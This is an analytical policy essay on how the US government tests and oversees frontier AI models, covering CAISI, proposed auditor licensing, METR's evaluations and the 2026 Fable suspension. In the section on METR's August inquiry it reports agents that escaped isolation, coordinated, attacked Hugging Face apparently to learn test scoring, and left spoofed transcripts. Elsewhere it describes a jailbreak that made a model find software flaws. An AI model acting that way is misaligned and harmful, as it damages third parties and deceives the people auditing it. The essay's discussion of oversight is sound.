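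In May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement, the administration extended its testing agreements to three more developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change from its earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. One could also see it as holding back working as intended, since the government responded once evidence of a danger appeared. Sacks described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", although in the same interview he said there was very little evidence of an imminent AI catastrophe.

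But the administration could expand testing in May only because a testing center already existed. Biden's officials had created it in 2023, before the harms were clear, and it signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably start too late. They recommend avoiding heavy regulation for now while spending very freely on the capacity to regulate well later.

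Advocates of restraint can reply that the government can test models and still keep its rules light. Knowing what a model can do doesn't oblige the government to forbid anything, and may help it choose a narrower measure. The executive order Trump signed in June 2026 took this approach by asking companies to share certain advanced models voluntarily.

Sacks is less comfortable with the idea. In August, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), he warned that voluntary standards and pre-release tests could become mandatory, and called them a "Trojan horse" for an AI version of FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. But the next month he welcomed some transparency and auditing standards, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. The House bill's limits on how governments may use companies' disclosures to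 CAISI would address his fear but also make it harder to act on a danger that the tests revealed.

ABC News reported that by November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Officials could still learn from unpublished tests, but these were unavailable to courts, customers and most members of Congress, who must respond if the government holds back.

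## The view that outside testers should do the technical work

Even a government that plans to regulate lightly needs someone to test frontier models, but the testers don't have to be government employees. Private accounting firms audit every company listed on an American stock exchange. The companies pay for the audits, while public bodies set the rules and can penalize an auditor who breaks them. Supporters of outside testing want a similar system for AI, in which officials would decide how safe a model should be and private specialists would work out how to check.

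Private testers are attractive partly because they can pay market salaries and don't have to follow civil-service hiring rules. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects the work to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from the world's AI safety institutes. Competing testers may also replace an outdated test sooner than Congress can amend a law.

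### Licensed private auditors

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed a market for private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Clark had helped write the 2021 proposal that governments measure AI themselves, so he evidently thought the two ideas were compatible.

An earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), describes the mechanism. The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. Each AI developer hires one of these regulators, which supervises the developer directly using its own techniques. Officials supervise the regulators, mainly by checking whether they achieve the outcome.

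The private regulators can compete on things like price, but not on how well they serve the public, because the government holds them all to the same goal. The scheme could fail if officials can't measure whether regulators meet that goal, because the regulator that asks the least of its customers would then probably win the most business. Hadfield and Clark concede that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances.

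In June 2026 Representative Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would apply the idea to frontier developers. CAISI would license the auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations, and every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own published safety framework and whether the framework was good enough, and would report to CAISI. Audits would take place at least twice a year, and CAISI's director could order more, the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. But Transformer points out that the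 draft would not require companies to take their auditors' advice.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed as pending in committee in early September. It would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of the licensing and require the full audit only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Somewhat smaller developers would need only an annual check that they follow their own framework.

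The developer would choose and pay its auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to please the developer. The under secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules and confirm that each applicant is independent of the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent.

The bill sets the goal that developers must meet, which is to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Applicants for a license would propose their own tests and methods, and the under secretary would have to find every element of their plan adequate.

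The science may not be advanced enough for outside testers to do this work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns that the terms "auditing" and "verifying" imply more than anyone can now measure. Researchers have no settled method for determining whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. AI auditors would have to invent many of their standards while applying them, whereas accountants check a company's books against standards their profession has refined for decades.

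Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The public would get a redacted copy within 30 days. After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to describe in writing the steps it had taken or planned to take. The auditor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps were adequate.

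Like the draft, the bill does not expressly require companies to follow the auditor's recommendations, but it directs the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development or use. A first order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. If the auditor found a serious but less urgent weakness, the company might be free to reject the auditor's recommendations, at least until the under secretary wrote stricter rules.

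Licensing would give auditors a reason to report problems bluntly. An auditor could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, approves of letting officials withdraw the license of a verifier whose work proves inadequate in practice. For a catastrophic risk, however, officials may not learn that the work was inadequate until after the disaster that the audit was supposed to prevent.

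The bill also shields auditors from almost all lawsuits over such disasters, except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without this protection, few firms might take on a risk too large for any insurer to cover. But it also makes the loss of a license the main penalty for careless auditing, so holding auditors accountable depends largely on whether officials can recognize careless work.

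King, who supports the bill, identifies two gaps in its coverage. A company that had spent well over $10 billion before earning any revenue would escape the full audit. The bill also sets a threshold for how much computing must be used to train a model before it counts as a frontier model, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. A developer that found a more efficient training method could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold.

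### Federally funded research centers

If the government pays assessors, developers can't influence them through fees. In October 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) do the assessments.

Liu's proposal would change the testing system set up by Executive Order 14409. Under that system, the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard for AI hacking ability and decides which models meet it, and nobody else with the right technical knowledge is in a position to catch the agency's mistakes. Liu wants the Defense Department to designate existing FFRDCs as assessors. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense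 Analyses. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money because their contracts limit outside work.

Cleared federal agencies would receive the assessments and make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud-computing services. A bad result would have limited consequences because the order is voluntary. If a model crossed the threshold, its developer, if participating, would be asked to share it with the government for up to 30 days before giving it to outside partners.

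These centers would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The Defense Department would choose the assessors. The centers' existing relationships with the agencies, which Liu counts as an advantage, would help them work quickly. But a laboratory that relies on the Defense Department for its budget may hesitate to report that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, has designed a poor test. Classified results would also do little to help the public learn whether a model is safe.

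### Nonprofits working by agreement

Neither of those systems existed as of early December 2026. Instead, developers negotiated their own terms with the outsiders they invited in. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

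Funding varies among evaluators. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, although it used the company's models for free. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither was available. Stanciuc adds that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or must report.

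METR's November study shows how much an outsider can learn this way. METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models help build their successors could advance faster than anyone expects. It put the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees into the company for more than eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

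METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For Anthropic's models, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration but stressed how uncertain this was.

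Readers can't fully check the conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a reasonable concern if one fears a race, but withholding such information also benefits a company with competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know what kind of evidence they are missing.

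Midway through, Anthropic also limited the work by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

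SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that its staff have friends at AI companies and share a building with some of those companies' employees, and Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify them. The more serious charge is that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

These ties haven't kept METR from contradicting Anthropic. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that a survey it cited was weak evidence. In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company called it plausible that it had passed that point, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Without an outside reviewer who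 had access to the company, the public would have had only the more reassuring version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

METR's August inquiry was much shorter. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. They appear to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging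 Face incident*. About 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, so auditors who rely on a company's records could be misled.

OpenAI was more forthcoming than Anthropic would be in November. It removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise, according to the report's opening as it appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The two cases involved different secrets, so they don't prove that one company is more open than the other, but in both cases the company decided what outsiders could publish.

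Neither inquiry obliged anyone to act. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz therefore endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for information the public can't see. The FRONTIER Act would make a subpoena less necessary, because auditors could demand any information they reasonably needed and the under secretary could read their unredacted reports. Redactions would still keep secrets from the public and competitors.

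### A test built with the government

Outsiders can also build a test and leave the government to interpret it. Scale AI, which builds training data and tests for AI, did this with CAISI in a partnership announced in February 2025. The partnership's first product, DualChem, appeared twenty months later. It measures how much a model helps a novice with chemistry that could be used for useful or harmful purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

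Experts put together 600 questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level training reviewed them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the models did not refuse more often when a question offered little benefit and a lot of risk. Even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question, they usually answered it.

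CAISI chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale contributed its experience in building tests. Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train models on them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, offered to repeat the process in any field the government cared about, but said the government had to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. For that analysis, the government needs people who understand both chemistry and the limits of the test, because an official can't judge whether a model is dangerous from a score of 67 percent alone.

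### The FAA and the 737 MAX

The main objection to outside testing is that a government handing over the technical work because it lacks experts may also be unable to tell a good auditor from a bad one. Aviation is a well-documented example.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers help certify their own planes. Some of Boeing's own employees could approve designs on the agency's behalf. In October 2018 and March 2019, two new 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software known as MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

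The House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes how the delegation failed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

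Later in development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the plane's tail. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they did not. In 2021 the inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities had found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the software, and was too little involved, to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it.

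The comparison with Boeing is imperfect, and one difference favors the AI proposals. The people who checked Boeing's designs were Boeing employees, whereas a licensed AI auditor would work for a separate organization and report directly to the government. Financial audits are closer to the AI proposals in this respect, because the client hires an outside firm. But the FAA had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It had certified aircraft for decades, employed many engineers, and could refuse to certify a plane. It still misunderstood an important piece of software, so a new office with a small staff could easily misunderstand a frontier model.

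### How much expertise delegation requires

Defenders of delegation can reply that the 737 MAX shows the danger of delegating carelessly, and that no government could do all the work itself. Congress seems to have agreed. The aircraft certification law it passed in December 2020 kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf, and must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions about critical design features.

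The FRONTIER Act gives a fair idea of the AI expertise the government would have to keep. Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary's staff would have to write minimum requirements for audits. They would then have to judge each applicant's technical methods, and revoke a license if new technology made those methods obsolete. The under secretary could form panels of outside experts to help with licensing, but panels would probably be less useful when an auditor reported an imminent catastrophe and officials had days to decide whether to suspend a model. At a hearing on a suspension order, the commerce secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported it.

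Officials would also need to repeat some of the auditors' work. The bill lets the under secretary order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings, but another private auditor could do them. A government team that can run a sample of tests itself and notice when an auditor's results look wrong is a stronger safeguard. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board whose inspectors examine selected audits of public companies in this way.

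Such a team could be smaller than one that tested every model, but its members would need to be at least as skilled as the auditors they checked. King reaches a similar conclusion, even though he wants private auditors to do the assessments. He urges Congress to "invest heavily" in CAISI so that it can supply shared testing methods. Delegation may not be cheap for the government, either. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, more than the $84 million minimum that IFP estimated for in-house work, although CAISI's duties under the draft went well beyond licensing auditors.

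Experts of this kind also need managers who listen to them. The House committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical specialists at Boeing's urging, and hiring more specialists would not have prevented that.

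## The view that authority and independence are missing, not expertise

Some observers consider government experts' lack of power a worse weakness in American AI policy than any shortage of experts. CAISI's testers cannot stop a release, and other officials can restrict an AI model without asking them. Even at the FAA, which could refuse to certify an airplane, managers overruled the agency's specialists.

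Transformer wrote in July 2026 that CAISI "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined." By its account, CAISI is small but is reputed to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. But nobody in the government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to him or his colleagues.

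More money alone would not change this. CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year loan, and a House bill would raise its funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that CAISI could do roughly what it does now with the increase, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Critics of the present arrangement usually want CAISI to have both authority and independence. Authority would mean that someone had to act on its findings, or at least respond to them, and independence would mean that its staff could report an unwelcome finding without a superior suppressing it. A president's personal adviser may have a lot of influence but little independence, while officials may ignore an independent inspector.

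The main evidence that CAISI already has enough expertise is its reputation. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the UK AI Security Institute with finding several vulnerabilities and credit CAISI with none. CAISI's testers may have found fewer, or the companies may have left CAISI's findings out. The claim that others disregard CAISI's testers is easier to examine, because much of it concerns events in 2026.

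### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, but within days it picked Chris Fall instead. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department confirmed the change. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

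Only unnamed sources have given a reason for Burns's removal. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. His LinkedIn profile listed the job. Accounts also differ on whether he had started at CAISI. Mitchell's sources said he was still being onboarded, while Axios reported that he lost the post after four days.

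Officials had a defensible reason to hesitate over Burns, though it may not have been their actual reason. His former employer, Anthropic, was fighting the Pentagon in court, and CAISI's director would oversee tests of Anthropic's models and its competitors'. A director with such a conflict would usually stay out of matters involving the former employer, but that would have been awkward here because Anthropic's models soon became the most contentious ones the government had to assess. The administration does not seem to have objected to industry experience as such, since Christiano kept his job. But if the White House did remove a director within days over a former employer, his successors had reason to wonder how secure their jobs would be if they reported an unwelcome finding.

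Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV. On July 20 the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning after three months. An official told Axios that his appointment "was always intended to be temporary", but in April the department had announced him simply as the next director. In October he became a vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, according to CSIS (2026).

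Arvind Raman, director of NIST since June 30, also became CAISI's acting director. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by November 8, when the Associated Press reported on the center, and no appointment had become public by early December.

### The halt on publication

In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It never explained why, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The deletion apparently did not end CAISI's work, since two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

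On June 9 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of them, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's report. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. CAISI would continue testing and share its results inside the government. Asked about the pause, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

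The order directs the Treasury and CISA to work with the National Security Agency on its classified test of hacking ability. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed this assigned a new group to work that CAISI was already doing.

The obvious argument for secrecy is that a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could teach criminals to do the same, and a list of what a model can break into could help them choose targets. The Journal's sources said officials were increasingly worried that hackers and makers of biological weapons would misuse advanced models.

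This justifies withholding some results but not necessarily all of them. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a similar point in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on June 26. Budd praised the National Security Agency's expertise and agreed that the government had to protect critical systems. But he noted that CAISI's published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had described serious security weaknesses and helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Anyone can download those models, so a hostile government can look for the same weaknesses itself. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible".

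### Reporting to the White House

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Its sources gave different explanations, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, while a senior Commerce official said that Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, the White House was already helping to run the center when officials halted its publications.

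The Associated Press probably described the same change in a November article on ABC News. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

Some people think the move could make CAISI more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. CAISI is a small unit inside NIST, which is part of a department with many other concerns. If CAISI's staff worked directly for Cairncross, he could take their results to a meeting with cabinet members the same day.

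Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Appointees could also exaggerate a danger from a company they disliked. The new arrangement gives officials more chances to hear from the testers, but it does not require them to follow the testers' advice or explain why they rejected it.

It may not even bring the testers close to the people who matter most. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the new Super Intelligence Force (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross is among its four leaders.

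### How the government restricted Mythos and Fable

The government had testers available when it issued its June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Relations between the two were already tense before the models came out on June 9. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organizations that would get access to Mythos, and the company later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off the firm's access when the government asked.

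*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) repeats a Washington Post account that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. Some of the worry was therefore about who could use Mythos, and testing the model would not resolve that.

The government had nevertheless helped test Fable. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic worked with American and British officials and private testers who tried to get around the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, meaning a workaround that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but the company warned that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. It also says the government explicitly approved the release. But an administration official told Axios in *They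 screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws that it should have refused to look for. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

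Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. According to an Anthropic source, at about 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same results. Lutnick's letter followed late that afternoon, and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

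NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick among those involved in the talks, along with Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, and three White House aides. It mentions no one from CAISI. Reports differ slightly on Trump's role. The officials decided and the president signed off soon afterward, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. A U.S. official later said that Lutnick had called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

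The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. Under export law, letting a foreign citizen inside the United States use a controlled technology can count as exporting it. Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because Lutnick had relied on powers that Congress did not design for AI systems open to the public.

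So the government had power over Anthropic that Friday, even if the legal basis for it was doubtful. The Commerce secretary held that power and apparently had no legal duty to consult CAISI before using it.

### Whether CAISI's findings counted

Kessler gave the best on-the-record evidence that they did. At a House hearing in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked him about reports of Jassy's call. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When Jayapal pressed him on whether his bureau had done this analysis, he replied that assessing models was CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026).

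That doesn't mean CAISI recommended the order, or even that it found the jailbreak dangerous. CAISI reportedly ran tests days before the shutdown, but if it ran them before Amazon's warning, they may not have covered the technique that alarmed officials. An unnamed official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the problem needed attention. Less than two days passed between Jassy's call and the order, so any tests in between must have been quick.

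CAISI could have helped determine whether Amazon's method gave users anything dangerous that they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models and found that three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, said the researchers had tried the method on known flaws and on flaws they had planted in code.

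In response, one administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none met the bar Mythos had set. Fable was the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger safeguards, so a gap in those safeguards might expose stronger abilities than the same gap in a weaker model would. Testers could check whether Amazon's method reached those abilities. Anthropic says it did not, but CAISI's conclusion is not public.

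CAISI had more influence over how the models came back. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where Fall led technical meetings while Lutnick was abroad. A U.S. official told Axios that Anthropic arrived hoping to prove it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the National Security Agency judged its changes inadequate, and the company made further changes.

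Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. On June 26 the Commerce Department let selected American organizations use Mythos again, and four days later it lifted the remaining restrictions.

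If the official's account is accurate, CAISI helped change what Anthropic had to do before Fable could return, and Transformer was too pessimistic in describing the center as sidelined. But the account does not show how much of the change was due to CAISI. The National Security Agency had wanted controls from the start and reached the same conclusion, and a company would have been unwise to ignore its view.

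Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This does not necessarily contradict the official, because the researchers could think highly of the safeguards and still want one gap closed. But if CAISI thought well of the original safeguards on June 12, the order probably went beyond what its testers would have advised. Anthropic and the unnamed official each had an interest in the story they told, and CAISI published no report to check either account against.

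### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government held back OpenAI's next model without issuing an order. The administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, reportedly because of a similar worry about hacking, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. On June 26 OpenAI released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

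In early July, OpenAI was still holding daily technical discussions with the government, and officials later approved the release. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in both the delay and the approval, although the outlet did not describe any tests the center ran.

OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but two weeks earlier it had watched Anthropic lose its newest products in one evening. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in Trump's June order. The threat of an export control therefore gives the administration some authority over releases even when it only makes a request. CAISI benefits only if the officials making the request want its advice.

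### The questions from Congress

Members of Congress tried to find out what part the testers had played. On June 18, four House members from both parties, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a U.S. House of Representatives letter (2026). They asked him to explain the technical evaluations behind the order and say who took part in them. They also asked whether models still on sale had the same abilities, whether the government had judged those models by the same standard, and who would decide when Anthropic could restore access.

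Kessler testified in July that the order had not gone through interagency review because an is-informed letter did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licenses, but they did not have to approve this letter. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Five Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick, Bessent and four other officials on August 3 (U.S. Senate letter, 2026). They asked which agencies and officials evaluate a model's risks and which make the decision, including what role CAISI plays. They also asked how the administration would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and whether a company could present technical evidence and appeal.

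The senators supported acting against serious risks but worried that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. They wanted Congress to write a public process into law. They also asked how the administration records the changes it tells developers to make, including changes it requests informally under the threat of export controls.

### What would show that expertise changed a decision

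To tell whether testers changed a decision, one would need to know what officials intended before hearing from them, what the testers reported, and what the officials then did. A meeting between the two groups is weak evidence by itself, and so is CAISI's approval of a model that everyone already wanted to release.

Public accounts of the June 12 order don't include what CAISI reported. Its staff may have told Lutnick that the jailbreak was serious, in which case he acted on expert advice even though no tester appears in accounts of the talks. They may instead have considered it minor, or nobody may have asked them in time.

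The later negotiations are better evidence, because the testers reportedly rejected a fix and Anthropic then had to improve it. Dated test results showing what CAISI objected to and what Anthropic changed in response would make this evidence much more convincing. A case in which CAISI disagreed with the National Security Agency or a cabinet member, and the decision followed CAISI's finding, would be stronger still, because the outcome could not be attributed to a more powerful office.

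Independence needs a different kind of evidence, such as a finding that embarrassed the administration or a favored company and still reached Congress unaltered. The halt on publication makes such a finding harder for outsiders to see, but lawmakers could look for one without exposing methods useful to hackers. The senators had offered to receive any classified part of the answer in a separate annex.

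## How long Congress and the White House take to respond

Outsiders can check how quickly the decisions of June 2026 came, though they can't establish how much CAISI's testers influenced them. The lag is the number of days from a chosen starting event, such as a model's release or a security incident, to each response. Voluntary agreements, executive orders and statutes need separate counts because they take different amounts of work and oblige companies to do different things.

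### From ChatGPT to the first order

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, which was 334 days after the release. Before that, his administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven leading AI companies in July and from eight more on September 12 (286 days after the release), according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

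Companies released at least six major language models while officials worked on the order: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, two generations of Anthropic's Claude and two of Meta's Llama.

The 334-day figure depends on counting from the release of ChatGPT, which made an existing kind of model easy to use. OpenAI had offered an earlier model of that kind, GPT-3, to developers since 2020, and counting from then makes the lag more than three years. Counting from the March 2023 release of GPT-4, a much more capable model, shortens it to 230 days.

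Unlike the commitments, part of Biden's order was compulsory. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, to make companies report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The order lasted only 448 days, until Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office.

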